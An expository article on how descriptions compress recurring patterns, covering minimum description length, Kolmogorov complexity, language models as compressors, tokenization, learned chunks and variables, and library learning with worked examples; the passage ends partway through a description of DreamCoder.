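# How concepts, functions and learned features compress recurring patterns

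## Storing a recurring pattern once: description length and abstraction

A person or a machine that meets the same pattern many times can store it once and refer to it afterwards. A speaker can say "dog" instead of listing fur, four legs and a bark each time. A programmer who needs the same twenty lines in five places can write them once as a function, a named piece of a program, and call it five times. Researchers who look inside neural networks describe something similar, a direction in the network's internal numbers that represents one property of the input and is used wherever that property appears. In each case one can ask what recurs, which part is stored, what each use requires and which details are left out. The theory that makes these questions precise comes from the study of codes.

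### Description length and two-part codes

The description length of an object is the number of bits (binary digits) or symbols needed to write it in a stated code. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 bits each. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, so a one-line program with a loop can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern. It can be compressed to a fixed fraction of its original length, about 72% if the ratio is exactly four to one.

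Most sequences of coin tosses can't be compressed much because there are too few short descriptions. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n bits and far fewer binary strings that are much shorter than n, so at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the sequences can shrink by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million. An object with a description much shorter than itself is therefore rare. The argument requires choosing the code before seeing the data. Anyone who has already seen a sequence can design a code that represents it as the single digit 1, but they learn nothing about the sequence by doing so.

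Many useful descriptions come in two parts. Suppose a physicist has a table of the heights from which an object fell and the times it took to land. She can first write down the coefficients of a formula that links height to time, and then, next to the heights, only the small deviations of the measured times from the formula. This is a two-part code: a description that first states a general pattern and then the details the pattern does not settle. With H for the pattern (the hypothesis) and D for the data, its length is

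L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(D|H) is the length of the data once the reader has H. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, prefers the H that makes this sum smallest.

Curve fitting shows why both terms matter. A polynomial of degree at most n − 1 can pass through any n points, provided no two lie on the same vertical line. It leaves no errors to record, but its n coefficients take about as much room as the points did. A straight line takes almost no room but leaves large errors to record. A fairly simple curve with small errors usually gives the shortest total, and it also tends to predict new points from the same source better than the curve that passes through every point.

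The weak spot is L(H), the length of the hypothesis, because a given hypothesis may be long in one code and short in another. Grünwald calls the plain two-part method "crude" for this reason. Much of the later theory replaces it with universal codes, which compress any data nearly as well as the best hypothesis in a chosen set. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes the two-part code as the simplest of these. It is still the most useful one for thinking about abstraction, because it encodes the pattern separately from the details.

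### When a definition pays

The simplest pattern is a fixed part that occurs several times without any change. Let the part have m symbols and occur n times. Written out each time it takes n·m symbols. The alternative is to define it once, at a cost of m symbols plus d more for the name and punctuation of the definition, and then to refer to it n times at r symbols each. The saving is

n·m − (m + d + n·r).

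With m = 20, n = 5, d = 3 and r = 2, repeating the pattern takes 100 symbols and storing it once takes 20 + 3 + 10 = 33, which saves 67. In the next table, d and r stay the same while m and n vary.

| Length of the part (m) | Uses (n) | Written out each time | Defined once, then referenced | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 27 | 13 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
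| 3 | 5 | 15 | 16 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | −5 |

A definition shortens the total description when n is larger than (m + d)/(m − r). Defining a long part saves space from its second use, defining a part of three symbols saves space only from its seventh, and defining a part no longer than its own reference never does. The reference length r also depends on how many other definitions there are. Two letters can name 676 different parts, and a larger set needs longer names, so each rarely used part added makes references to the common ones slightly longer.

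The same accounting now appears in work on AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools. Some agents keep "skills", text files of instructions to which they add a warning or a procedure after each success or failure. In *SkillZip*, Bai, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a skill that repeats a rule against overwriting the source file in its introduction, in three branches of its workflow and in an example. Their method states such a rule once, at the level where it applies to every branch. It turns a recurring sequence of actions into a shared procedure only if this removes more text than defining and calling the procedure adds. The objective is a two-part code, a library plus a residue of exceptions and unique content, with one restriction that plain MDL lacks: every requirement found in the original must survive. Without this restriction, a method would often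 drop a rule that occurs once and guards against a rare disaster, because the rule has no repetition to compress and dropping it shortens the file. The guarantee covers only the requirements that the method's first step extracts, so Bai and colleagues copy doubtful passages word for word.

### Entropy and mutual information

So far, we have measured description length by counting the symbols in particular texts. Calculating an average length requires probabilities. The entropy of an uncertain quantity is the average number of bits needed to state its value in the best possible code. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A fair die has six equally likely faces, so its entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. No single throw takes 2.58 binary digits, but a code for long runs of throws can get arbitrarily close to that average per throw. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy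 of only 0.47 bits, because a code can give long runs of heads very short descriptions.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity saves, on average, in stating another. Stating the face of a fair die takes log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Someone who already knows the face is even needs only log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, a saving of 1 bit. Knowing the face also saves 1 bit in stating the parity, because parity has an entropy of 1 bit and the face determines it. An independent coin and die have a mutual information of zero. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves that if Z is computed from Y alone, Z cannot carry more information about a third quantity X than Y does. A summary of Y can therefore make the information about X easier to use, but it cannot add to it.

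### Why a predictor is also a compressor

Bédard uses a horse race to illustrate the link between probability and code length. Eight horses win with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each, and the goal is to send the winners of many races in as few bits as possible. Giving every horse a three-bit number takes 3 bits per race. Giving likelier horses shorter codewords, with lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6 bits, lowers the average to 2 bits per race, which is exactly the entropy.

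The horse with probability 1/8 gets a 3-bit codeword because each codeword rules out others, and shorter ones rule out more. For the receiver to know where each codeword ends, no codeword can be the beginning of another. A 3-bit codeword therefore uses up every string that begins with those three bits, which is one eighth of all strings. In general, a codeword of length l uses up a share 2⁻ˡ, and the shares, like probabilities, cannot add up to more than 1. The average length is smallest when each outcome's share equals its probability, so an outcome of probability p should get −log₂ p bits. Wrong beliefs about the probabilities make the code longer on average. For example, a sender who thinks all eight horses are equally likely to win uses 3 bits per race, one more than necessary.

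A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given what came before. Arithmetic coding uses those probabilities to encode the text in bits. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. If the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, A gets an interval of that width. If the next letter is I, with a probability of 0.6 after A, the coder keeps 0.6 of that interval, a width of 0.27, and so on to the end of the text. Any number inside the final interval identifies the text. A narrower interval needs a number with more binary digits, and the total is within about two bits of the sum of −log₂ p over all the symbols, where p is the probability the model gave each symbol. The receiver runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way and reads off the text.

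Training also minimises that sum. The usual training loss of a language model is the average of −log p for the symbol that came next, so a lower loss means a shorter code. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) traces an early neural version of this idea to Schmidhuber and Heil, who in 1996 trained a small network to predict characters and used its probabilities to compress text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to large models. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, while the common compressor gzip reduced it to 32.3%. Although Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, it also compressed image patches more than the image format PNG (58.5%) and short pieces of recorded speech more than the audio format FLAC (30.3%). The paper's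 abstract and results table give different figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 48.0% for images and 16.4% and 21.0% for speech.

These rates assume that the receiver already has the model. Delétang and colleagues also calculated the size of the two-part code, which includes the model's parameters at two bytes each. Chinchilla then needs about 140 gigabytes to convey one gigabyte of data, or 14,008% of the original size. A network of 3.2 million parameters, trained on the first tenth of the same Wikipedia file, came to 17.7% with its parameters included. For a file of that size, the smaller network is a much better explanation in the MDL sense. A larger model's extra parameters are justified only when there is more data to compress.

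Later work has mostly ignored the model's own size. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a test that ranks language models by how well they compress text, explicitly excludes parameter storage and so measures only L(D|H). That number may still be useful by itself. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) cite Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that models' compression rates are almost linearly related to their scores on tests of ability.

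The reverse claim, that a good compressor makes a good predictor, has less support. One can get predictions out of gzip by appending each possible next symbol to a text and checking how much longer the compressed file becomes. Delétang and colleagues did this with images and got noisy results. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, explain why the two directions differ. They call a compressor monotone if texts that come earlier in dictionary order get earlier codewords, as they do in arithmetic coding. They prove that next-symbol predictors and monotone compressors are interchangeable, with a loss of at most 2 bits on the expected length of a whole text. For other compressors, the equivalence fails if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist. For example,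 suppose a text consists of a long pseudorandom string of bits followed by the short seed that generated it. A compressor with the whole text can store just the seed, but a predictor reading from left to right can do no better than one bit per symbol on the string, because it looks random until the seed appears.

### The shortest program

All these lengths depend on a chosen code. Kolmogorov complexity removes most of that dependence by allowing any computer program as a description. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in another with an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter's length does not depend on x. Grünwald warns that this constant can dominate when the data are short.

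No program can compute K(x) for every x. Bédard's proof supposes that one exists and builds a larger program around it, which goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds some number B. If the supposed program and the added instructions take 1,000 bits, and writing B = 1,100 in a form that marks its own end takes another 21 bits, the larger program is 1,021 bits long. But it prints a string that no program of 1,100 bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the supposed program cannot exist. The argument is a precise version of an old paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that describes the number in nineteen syllables.

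Direct search fails for a related reason. One could run every program up to the length of x and keep the shortest that prints it, but some programs never stop and no general method tells which, as Vitányi (2020) points out in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*. The search still gives an upper bound, because K(x) cannot exceed the length of any program that prints x. For example, the combined length of a zip file and the program that unpacks it is such a bound. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that there is in general no way to certify that a bound is the best one. Practical MDL uses less powerful descriptions, such as polynomials, for which one can find the shortest.

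Even an exact value of K(x) would not measure how much of the description is pattern. A record of coin tosses has nearly the highest complexity possible for its length but contains nothing to learn. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring pattern and unpredictable information separately. They take the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a limit on computation. They call the information in that model epiplexity and count the unpredictable remainder as entropy. Photographs of animals have high epiplexity, but the same photographs with their pixels shuffled have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. The division depends on the observer's computing power, since pseudorandom numbers are noise to anyone who lacks the seed.

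### Compression and abstraction

An abstraction keeps what several instances share and omits the details in which they differ. Abstraction often shortens a description, but not always, and some compression involves no abstraction.

A zip file is short partly because the original contains repeated strings, but its codes for those strings work only in that file. A reader cannot name one and use it in another document, as a programmer can with a function. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that understanding something makes compression possible, and it considers the zip file as an objection. It replies that even a file compressor responds to some structure in the text, and that very different structures can be used to compress the same data. It contrasts the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer, who both compress but gain different predictive power from it. The reply is fair,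 and it implies that a short code alone does not show whether the structure behind it is useful elsewhere.

An abstraction omits the details that differ between its instances. Suppose five strings of 20 symbols share their first 16 symbols and differ in the last 4. Writing them all out takes 100 symbols. Storing the shared part once takes 19, including the usual 3 symbols of overhead. Each string then needs a 2-symbol reference and its own last 4 symbols, which adds 30 for a total of 49. The shared part is the abstraction. If we keep it and the references but discard the 20 symbols of detail, only 29 symbols remain, and we know that five strings of this kind occurred but not which ones. Compression is lossless if the original can be recovered exactly and lossy if only part of it can. The abstraction alone is lossy, so a lossless code must also store the omitted details, here the last 4 symbols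 of each string.

*Exploring Structures of Inferential Mechanisms through Simplistic Digital Circuits* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction between packing, which re-encodes its inputs and need not lose anything, and zooming out, which loses detail. *Atomic Units of X* (2026) defines abstraction as a selective compression that drops surface variation and keeps what prediction, explanation or action requires. What to keep therefore depends on the purpose. JPEG and MP3 discard what human eyes and ears hardly register, so they would be poor formats for an instrument that could detect it. Qin and Zhang make this dependence explicit by counting a reconstruction as successful if it agrees with the original on a stated list of observations, whatever else differs. The purpose can also be stated in terms of mutual information. The information bottleneck, a method that later proved useful for word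 meanings, weighs the detail a category keeps against the information it gives about a quantity of interest. Condensation, a more recent theory, addresses when different learners will arrive at the same hidden variables.

The difference between compression and abstraction has no settled definition, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists it among its open questions. The working distinction, based on a reusable part and omitted detail, is enough to compare cases, but it does not explain how a learner chooses one part over another.

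### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors, and they stay fixed when the network is in use. The network processes an input in a series of stages, called layers. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, depend on the input.

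Most large language models use a design called the transformer, which works on tokens. Tokens are pieces of text such as words, parts of words or single characters, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary is a store of recurring strings, and enlarging it doesn't always improve compression. Delétang and colleagues compared vocabularies of different sizes on their Wikipedia data. For a network with 200,000 parameters, going from single characters to 20,000 tokens improved the compression rate from 22.9% to 19.3%, but for one with 38 million it worsened the rate from 6.4% to 9.0%. Longer tokens reduce the number of tokens in a text, but they make each prediction harder because there are more candidates for the next token.

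Inside the transformer every token has a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which begins as an entry in a table. Each layer has two components. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, with weights that decide which positions matter for the token at hand. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both components add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

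new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

Each layer reads and updates this running vector, which is called the residual stream. Later layers can use the information an early layer writes into it unless some layer overwrites that information. After the last layer, the network turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and an arithmetic coder uses these probabilities.

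A transformer can thus predict using a recurring pattern stored in its weights, which persist, or one present in its input text, which it reads through attention. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, found that the two sources can substitute for each other. They trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on the same amount of text from old books, varying only how much of it the model could process at once. Scores on questions answered without supporting text rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens and then fell. In a second experiment, they adapted existing models to question sets accompanied by relevant documents. This raised accuracy when helpful documents were present later and lowered it when they were absent or misleading. Relevant documents also shifted training pressure towards attention and away from the feed-forward networks,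 which researchers often associate with stored knowledge. Uzunoglu and colleagues infer that training puts less pressure on a model to store a regularity in its weights when the surrounding text already supplies it.

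## Chunks and variables in sequences of symbols

A chunk is a sequence of symbols stored and used as one unit. The simplest way to find chunks is to look for neighbouring symbols that often occur together. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage described in 1994 as a way to compress files, replaces the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols with a new symbol, then repeats this on the result. Later pairs can include the new symbols, so long chunks build up from short ones.

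### Merging pairs by hand

The string aababcababcabcd, an example from *Learning Directly from Grammar Compressed Text* (2020), has 15 symbols. Its most frequent pair is ab, which occurs five times. Writing A for ab leaves 10 symbols of text and adds a dictionary entry of two symbols. The most frequent pair is then Ac, which occurs three times, and replacing it with B leaves 7 symbols of text. The table also includes a third merge, which does not reduce the combined length of the text and dictionary.

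| Merge | Text | Symbols in text | Symbols in dictionary | Total | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | aababcababcabcd | 15 | 0 | 15 | 30.0 |
| A = ab | aAAcAAcAcd | 10 | 2 | 12 | 27.9 |
| B = Ac | aABABBd | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28.4 |
| C = AB | aCCBd | 5 | 6 | 11 | 30.9 |

Each merge removes one symbol from the text per occurrence and adds two to the dictionary, so merging a pair saves symbols only if it occurs at least three times. AB occurs only twice, so merging it saves nothing. The last column follows *Grammar Compressed Sequences with Rank/Select Support* (2019), which counts log₂ r bits for every symbol in the text and the dictionary, where r is the number of different symbols in use. Each symbol takes 2 bits when there are four different symbols and about 2.58 bits when there are six. By this stricter count, even the second merge makes the total slightly longer.

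The dictionary and the remaining text together form a grammar, a set of rules that each rewrite one symbol as several. The rules are nested, since B stands for Ac and A stands for ab. Re-Pair, a compressor that Larsson and Moffat published in 1999, makes the same merges as BPE but stops when another merge would no longer shorten the text plus the rules. It doesn't always find the smallest grammar. *Practical and Effective Re-Pair Compression* (2017) points out that finding the smallest grammar is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly for every string.

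Re-Pair needs the whole string before it starts. Nevill-Manning and Witten's *Identifying Hierarchical Structure in Sequences* introduced Sequitur, which reads one symbol at a time and enforces two constraints: no adjacent pair may appear twice in the grammar, and every rule must be used at least twice. On abcdbcabcd, it makes a rule A → bc as soon as the second bc arrives. Three symbols later, a third bc creates a repeated aA, which becomes a rule B. The final d then makes Bd a repeated pair, so Sequitur adds a rule C → Bd. That leaves B with only one use, so Sequitur deletes it and moves its contents into C. The result is S → CAC, A → bc and C → aAd, or 8 symbols instead of 10. On the English text of Genesis, Sequitur split "beginning" into "begin" and "ning", whereas a linguist would identify the suffix as "-ing", because Sequitur relies only on repetition.

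### From chunks to tokens

Most language models read text in chunks of this kind. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) describes BPE as the dominant way of making tokens. In this use, BPE stops merging at a chosen vocabulary size, rather than when further merges no longer improve compression. Llama 3's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and each token covers 4.57 bytes of English text on average. Tokens also help ordinary compressors. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026), converting text to tokens first improved compression by roughly 10–20%. The benefit depends on the text used to build the vocabulary. Training a tokenizer on more English text did not consistently help it compress Turkish, Chinese or program code.

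If the tokenizer that compresses best also gave the best language model, developers could choose one without training any models. Earlier evidence conflicts. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) cites two studies in which higher compression correlated with better performance and a controlled study of English, by Schmidt and colleagues, in which it did not. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) compared 159 models in nine languages on 29 tokenizer measures, including compression. The choice of tokenizer mattered, since average scores varied by 4.5 percentage points in one set of 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, but none of the measures reliably predicted the scores. The strongest overall correlation was 0.27, for the number of tokens that begin with a space,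 and almost every measure correlated with better results on some tasks and worse results on others. The largest models had about a billion parameters and many of the smaller ones scored near chance on some tasks, so larger models might behave differently.

Limisiewicz and colleagues instead measured how many bits per byte a trained model needs to encode new text. Most of their 1,308 models were Byte Latent Transformers, which group bytes inside the network instead of using a fixed vocabulary, so the researchers could set the average group length. For a fixed amount of training computation, longer groups lowered the bits per byte up to a point and then raised it. The best length was 3.69 bytes for a budget of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and 3.33 bytes for a budget 20 times larger, both below BPE's 4.57.

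They also trained models with ordinary tokenizers. At the largest budget, models using standard BPE needed 0.848 bits per byte, and those using a version with 90% of its vocabulary disabled needed nearly the same, 0.847. Models using SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words and average 6.16 bytes, needed 0.858. The dictionary that shortens the text most by itself therefore does not give the shortest code once a model predicts the tokens. Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect that shorter tokens help because the model uses more computation on each stretch of text. A model with longer tokens still takes less computation to run, so Lopardo and colleagues think compression is worth measuring even though it does not predict quality.

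### Frames with a slot

All these dictionaries depend on exact repetition. "The cat sat" and "the dog sat" share two words that are not next to each other, so no merge of adjacent symbols can store what the sentences have in common. A chunk for each whole sentence would not help with "the fox sat". Nevill-Manning and Witten acknowledge this limit, writing that Sequitur's rules "are not generalized and generate only one string". A frame such as "the X sat" generates one string for each word that X can stand for.

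X is a variable here, a symbol that stands for any one of a set of chunks. Wu, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences*, propose a way to learn both chunks and variables from a sequence that nobody has labelled. Their hierarchical variable learning model (HVM) starts with single symbols and goes through the sequence repeatedly:

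1. It divides the sequence into units, at each point taking the longest stored chunk that matches what comes next. The chunks sit in a tree, grouped by their shared beginnings, so HVM does not have to check every one.
2. It counts how often each chunk occurs and how often each chunk follows each other one.
3. It tests whether neighbouring chunks are independent. If A and B each make up a tenth of 1,000 units, chance alone would put B after A about 10 times. If B follows A 60 times, HVM joins them into a new chunk AB. The threshold is a significance level of 0.05.
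4. It looks for chunks that have the same left neighbour and the same right neighbour. "Cat" and "dog" both follow "the" and precede "sat", so HVM groups them as a variable X and stores "the X sat" as a new chunk.

HVM then deletes chunks and variables it has not used and reads the sequence again with the new dictionary. Since chunks can contain variables and variables can stand for chunks, the structure becomes more nested with each pass.

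The fourth step uses counts of pairs, so HVM can group "cat" and "dog" without having seen either complete sentence, provided "the cat", "cat sat", "the dog" and "dog sat" are common enough. Wu and colleagues prove that the proposed group contains every true member if HVM has already learned the parts and divides the sequence exactly as the process that generated it did, but their proof does not rule out false members. A variable must have a chunk on each side, so HVM cannot learn a frame that begins or ends with a slot, and it cannot represent two chunks separated by a gap of varying length. HVM relies on the significance test and minimum frequencies, whereas Re-Pair checks whether a new rule shortens the description.

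### Comparison with Lempel-Ziv

Wu and colleagues compared HVM with LZ78, a classic compressor by Ziv and Lempel, on random 1,000-character snippets from four sources. LZ78 builds its dictionary as it reads. Each new entry is the longest existing entry that matches the upcoming text, plus the next symbol. In the table, parsed length and dictionary size are fractions of the original length. The paper's text defines these two ratios differently, but its figures fit only the definitions used here. The last two columns give the negative log-likelihood, the sum of −log p over the chunks used.

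| Text | Parsed length, LZ78 | Parsed length, HVM | Dictionary, LZ78 | Dictionary, HVM | −log p, LZ78 | −log p, HVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 2,838 | 1,953 |
| British National Corpus | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 3,137 | 3,108 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 3,157 | 3,253 |
| Film subtitles | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 3,395 | 3,764 |

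HVM's dictionary is about three to six times smaller than LZ78's, because LZ78 stores many phrases that it rarely uses again. But LZ78 produces a shorter sequence on three of the four texts. HVM's clearest success is on speech to children. The variables' contribution is easier to see when HVM is compared with an earlier model from the same group, which learns chunks but no variables. HVM's parsed sequences were shorter on all four texts, for example 0.36 against 0.51 on speech to children.

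The likelihood figures favour HVM more than they should. The paper's formula counts the information needed to name each chunk but not the information needed to specify which member filled each slot. LZ78's phrases have no slots, so its figure has no such omission. The 1,953 for HVM is therefore not the length of a code from which one could recover the text.

### Recalling sequences of colours

HVM is also meant as a model of human memory. *Two types of motifs enhance human recall and generalization of long sequences* (Wu, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) describes in full the experiment that provides the evidence for this. Participants watched 12 colours appear one at a time, in three groups of four, and then repeated the sequence on a keyboard. If each colour is written as a letter, the control group saw BADF DCBF FEDB in each of 40 training trials. The other group saw BXDF DXBF FXDB, where each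 X was A, C or E with equal probability. Both groups then had to recall new sequences of the form DXBF FXDB BXFD.

The group trained with the variable recalled the new sequences faster and more accurately. Two of the three new groups of colours are old frames in new positions, so participants could have reused those frames as well as the variable. The control group had seen the same two frames, but only with one colour in each slot. Wu, Thalmann and Schulz recruited 120 people and kept 97 after excluding those who were too slow, too inaccurate or did not speed up during training. They required at least 50% accuracy in the control group but only 20% in the variable group, whose task was harder. The HVM paper reports 112 participants.

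To compare HVM with people, Wu and colleagues trained it on the sequences shown up to each trial and calculated the negative log-likelihood of the next sequence, a measure of how improbable that sequence was under the model. This measure had a correlation of 0.86 with human recall time during training and 0.70 on the new sequences.

They then gave the same sequences, as letters in a prompt, to GPT-2 and several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. To measure how well each language model predicted the next sequence, they added up −log p over its tokens. None of the models predicted the new sequences better after training sequences with a variable than after fixed ones, although people and HVM did. Wu and colleagues conclude that language models do not transfer abstract variables as well as people do.

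The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the chunking model without variables also showed the benefit. A learner can therefore show it without representing a slot. During training, the language models' probabilities tracked human recall times more closely than HVM's did. Tokenization may also have interfered, since a tokenizer can merge letters such as BAD into one token and hide the slot's position. The newest model family tested dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

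### What each use of a variable costs

Wu, Thalmann and Schulz use three equally likely sequences, BADF, BBDF and BCDF, to explain how a variable saves bits. Identifying one of the three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The frame BXDF covers all of them, so once it is the only possibility, identifying it takes −log₂ 1 = 0 bits. But recovering the original sequence still requires specifying whether X was A, B or C, which takes the same 1.58 bits that the frame seemed to save.

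The variable shortens the dictionary. Three separate chunks of four symbols take 12 symbols, while the frame takes 4 and the list of members takes 3. The advantage grows when several frames share a variable. In the recall experiment, three frames with three possible colours in each slot would need nine chunks, or 36 symbols. With a shared variable, they need 12 symbols for the frames and 3 for the members. Someone who has learned the frames and the variable must still remember three colours in every trial, or about 4.75 bits, much as each call to a function has to include its arguments.

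Fillers take fewer bits to encode when some are more common than others. If "cat" fills a slot nine times in ten and "dog" fills it the rest of the time, each use takes 0.47 bits on average. Sharing one variable between frames can lose this saving. A code that treats "cat" and "dog" as equally likely in both "the X sat" and "the X barked" uses a full bit to encode X in the second frame, even though X is almost certainly "dog" there.

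A learner can also leave the fillers out, which makes its memory lossy. Wu and colleagues found that as HVM learned more layers of variables, it gave new sequences a higher probability, but its chunks determined the exact symbols less fully. Part of the gain in probability comes from not counting the fillers.

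## Functions extracted from a body of programs

In a function with an argument, the body is like a fixed frame and the argument is a slot that each call fills. Library learning is the search for such functions in a body of existing programs. The aim is to find the set of functions, or library, that minimizes the combined length of the definitions and the programs rewritten to use them.

Slots are easier to handle in programs than in plain text because a program forms a syntax tree, in which each operation is a node and its inputs are branches below it. The same slot can hold a single number or a long calculation, so a function's argument can represent a gap of varying length, which HVM could not do.

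### Three programs with the same shape

Suppose an online shop has three programs that calculate prices. Each multiplies an amount by 1.2 to add tax, adds 5 for delivery and rounds the result. Written with each operation before its inputs, they are:

1. (round (+ 5 (× 1.2 x)))
2. (round (+ 5 (× 1.2 (+ x y))))
3. (max 20 (round (+ 5 (× 1.2 (× 3 x)))))

The first prices one item, the second prices two different items together, and the third prices three of the same item with a minimum charge of 20. The part they share becomes a function f with one argument, a:

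f(a) = (round (+ 5 (× 1.2 a)))

The table counts every operation, number, variable and function name as one node.

| | Nodes before | Rewritten with f | Nodes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 6 | (f x) | 2 |
| Program 2 | 8 | (f (+ x y)) | 4 |
| Program 3 | 10 | (max 20 (f (× 3 x))) | 6 |
| Definition of f | 0 | name and body | 7 |
| Total | 24 | | 19 |

Each call replaces five fixed nodes with the name f, which saves 4 nodes. The definition adds 7, so f reduces the total size once it is used at least twice. f stores the tax rate, the delivery charge and the rounding, and each call supplies the amount.

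The tax rate could be an argument too. The function g(r, a) = (round (+ 5 (× r a))) also takes 7 nodes to define, but each call must include the rate and so saves only 3 nodes. On these programs, g saves 2 nodes in total and f saves 5. If the shop adds two programs of the same shape with a different tax rate, g applies to all five and saves 8 nodes, while f still saves 5. The best level of generality depends on which programs are in the collection.

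### Compression utility

Researchers score candidate functions with a compression utility. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, give a simple version for a set H of helpers, their word for reusable parts that someone saves while solving a task:

CU(H) = sum over every h in H of |h| · occ(h).

Here |h| is the number of basic operations and values in the helper h, and occ(h) is the number of programs in which h appears outside any other helper in H. This last condition prevents double counting. If the shop's library already contains f, a second helper for (× 1.2 a) adds nothing, because it appears only inside f.

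The function f has five fixed nodes and appears in three programs, so its utility is 15. It actually saved only 5 nodes, because the formula leaves out the 3 nodes that the calls take up and the 7 nodes of the definition. Since the definition isn't counted, storing a whole 10-node program that occurs once has a utility of 10, even though it makes the total longer. Hernandez Cano and colleagues limit this problem in their simulations by fixing the number of helpers. They describe their formula as the standard one, but the two systems they cite for it, DreamCoder and Stitch, both count the size of definitions.

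### Why one best helper is hard to find

Hernandez Cano and colleagues also prove that deciding whether any single helper reaches a given utility is NP-complete. A proposed helper is quick to check but, as with the smallest grammar, no known method finds one quickly in every case.

Their proof reduces programs to tuples, lists of fixed length with one symbol in each position. A helper requires some positions to match a given reference tuple and leaves the others open. Its utility is the number of fixed positions times the number of programs that match. The paper's example uses the symbols A, B, X and Y and the reference tuple (A, A, X). Three programs that fit its counts are (A, A, X), (A, A, Y) and (A, B, X). These are all the possible helpers, with a question mark for each open position:

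| Helper | Fixed positions | Matching programs | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, ?, ?) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (?, A, ?) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (?, ?, X) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (A, A, ?) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (A, ?, X) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (?, A, X) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (A, A, X) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Fixing more positions makes the helper larger, but fewer programs match it. The number of possible helpers grows from 7 with three positions to more than 10¹⁵ with 50.

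A large number of candidates doesn't make a problem hard by itself, since a clever method might skip most of them. The proof therefore shows that a fast method for helpers would also solve a problem that computer scientists already know to be NP-complete, called maximum edge biclique. Suppose we know which languages each of many people speaks. We want a group of people and a set of languages such that everyone in the group speaks every language in the set, and the number of people times the number of languages is as large as possible. To turn this into a helper problem, make each language a position and each person a program. The position holds the reference symbol if the person speaks the language, and otherwise a symbol that appears nowhere else. A helper that fixes some positions then matches exactly the people who speak all those languages, and its utility is the product we wanted to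 maximise. (The paper's version includes several copies of each program, which multiplies every utility by the same number.)

Real programs are trees rather than flat tuples, and a helper can match at several places in one program, so a search has more choices to consider. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and search can be much faster on the programs people write.

### DreamCoder: solving, refactoring and training

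Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) built DreamCoder, a system that had to find the programs as well as the functions. Its input was a basic programming language and typically 100 to 200 tasks, many with only a few examples of inputs and outputs. One task might be to turn [1 2 3] into [2 4 6]. DreamCoder then repeated a cycle of three phases.

In the first phase, the system searched for programs that solved the tasks, using its current library and a neural network that suggested which functions to try. It kept up to five programs for each task.

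In the second, it refactored these programs (rewrote them without changing what they do) and looked for new library functions that would shorten them. The score for a library included a probability that fell exponentially with the total size of its functions. Since stating something of probability p takes −log p bits, the number of bits needed for the definitions grew in proportion to their size. The score also included a penalty that grew with the number of adjustable probabilities the library needed.

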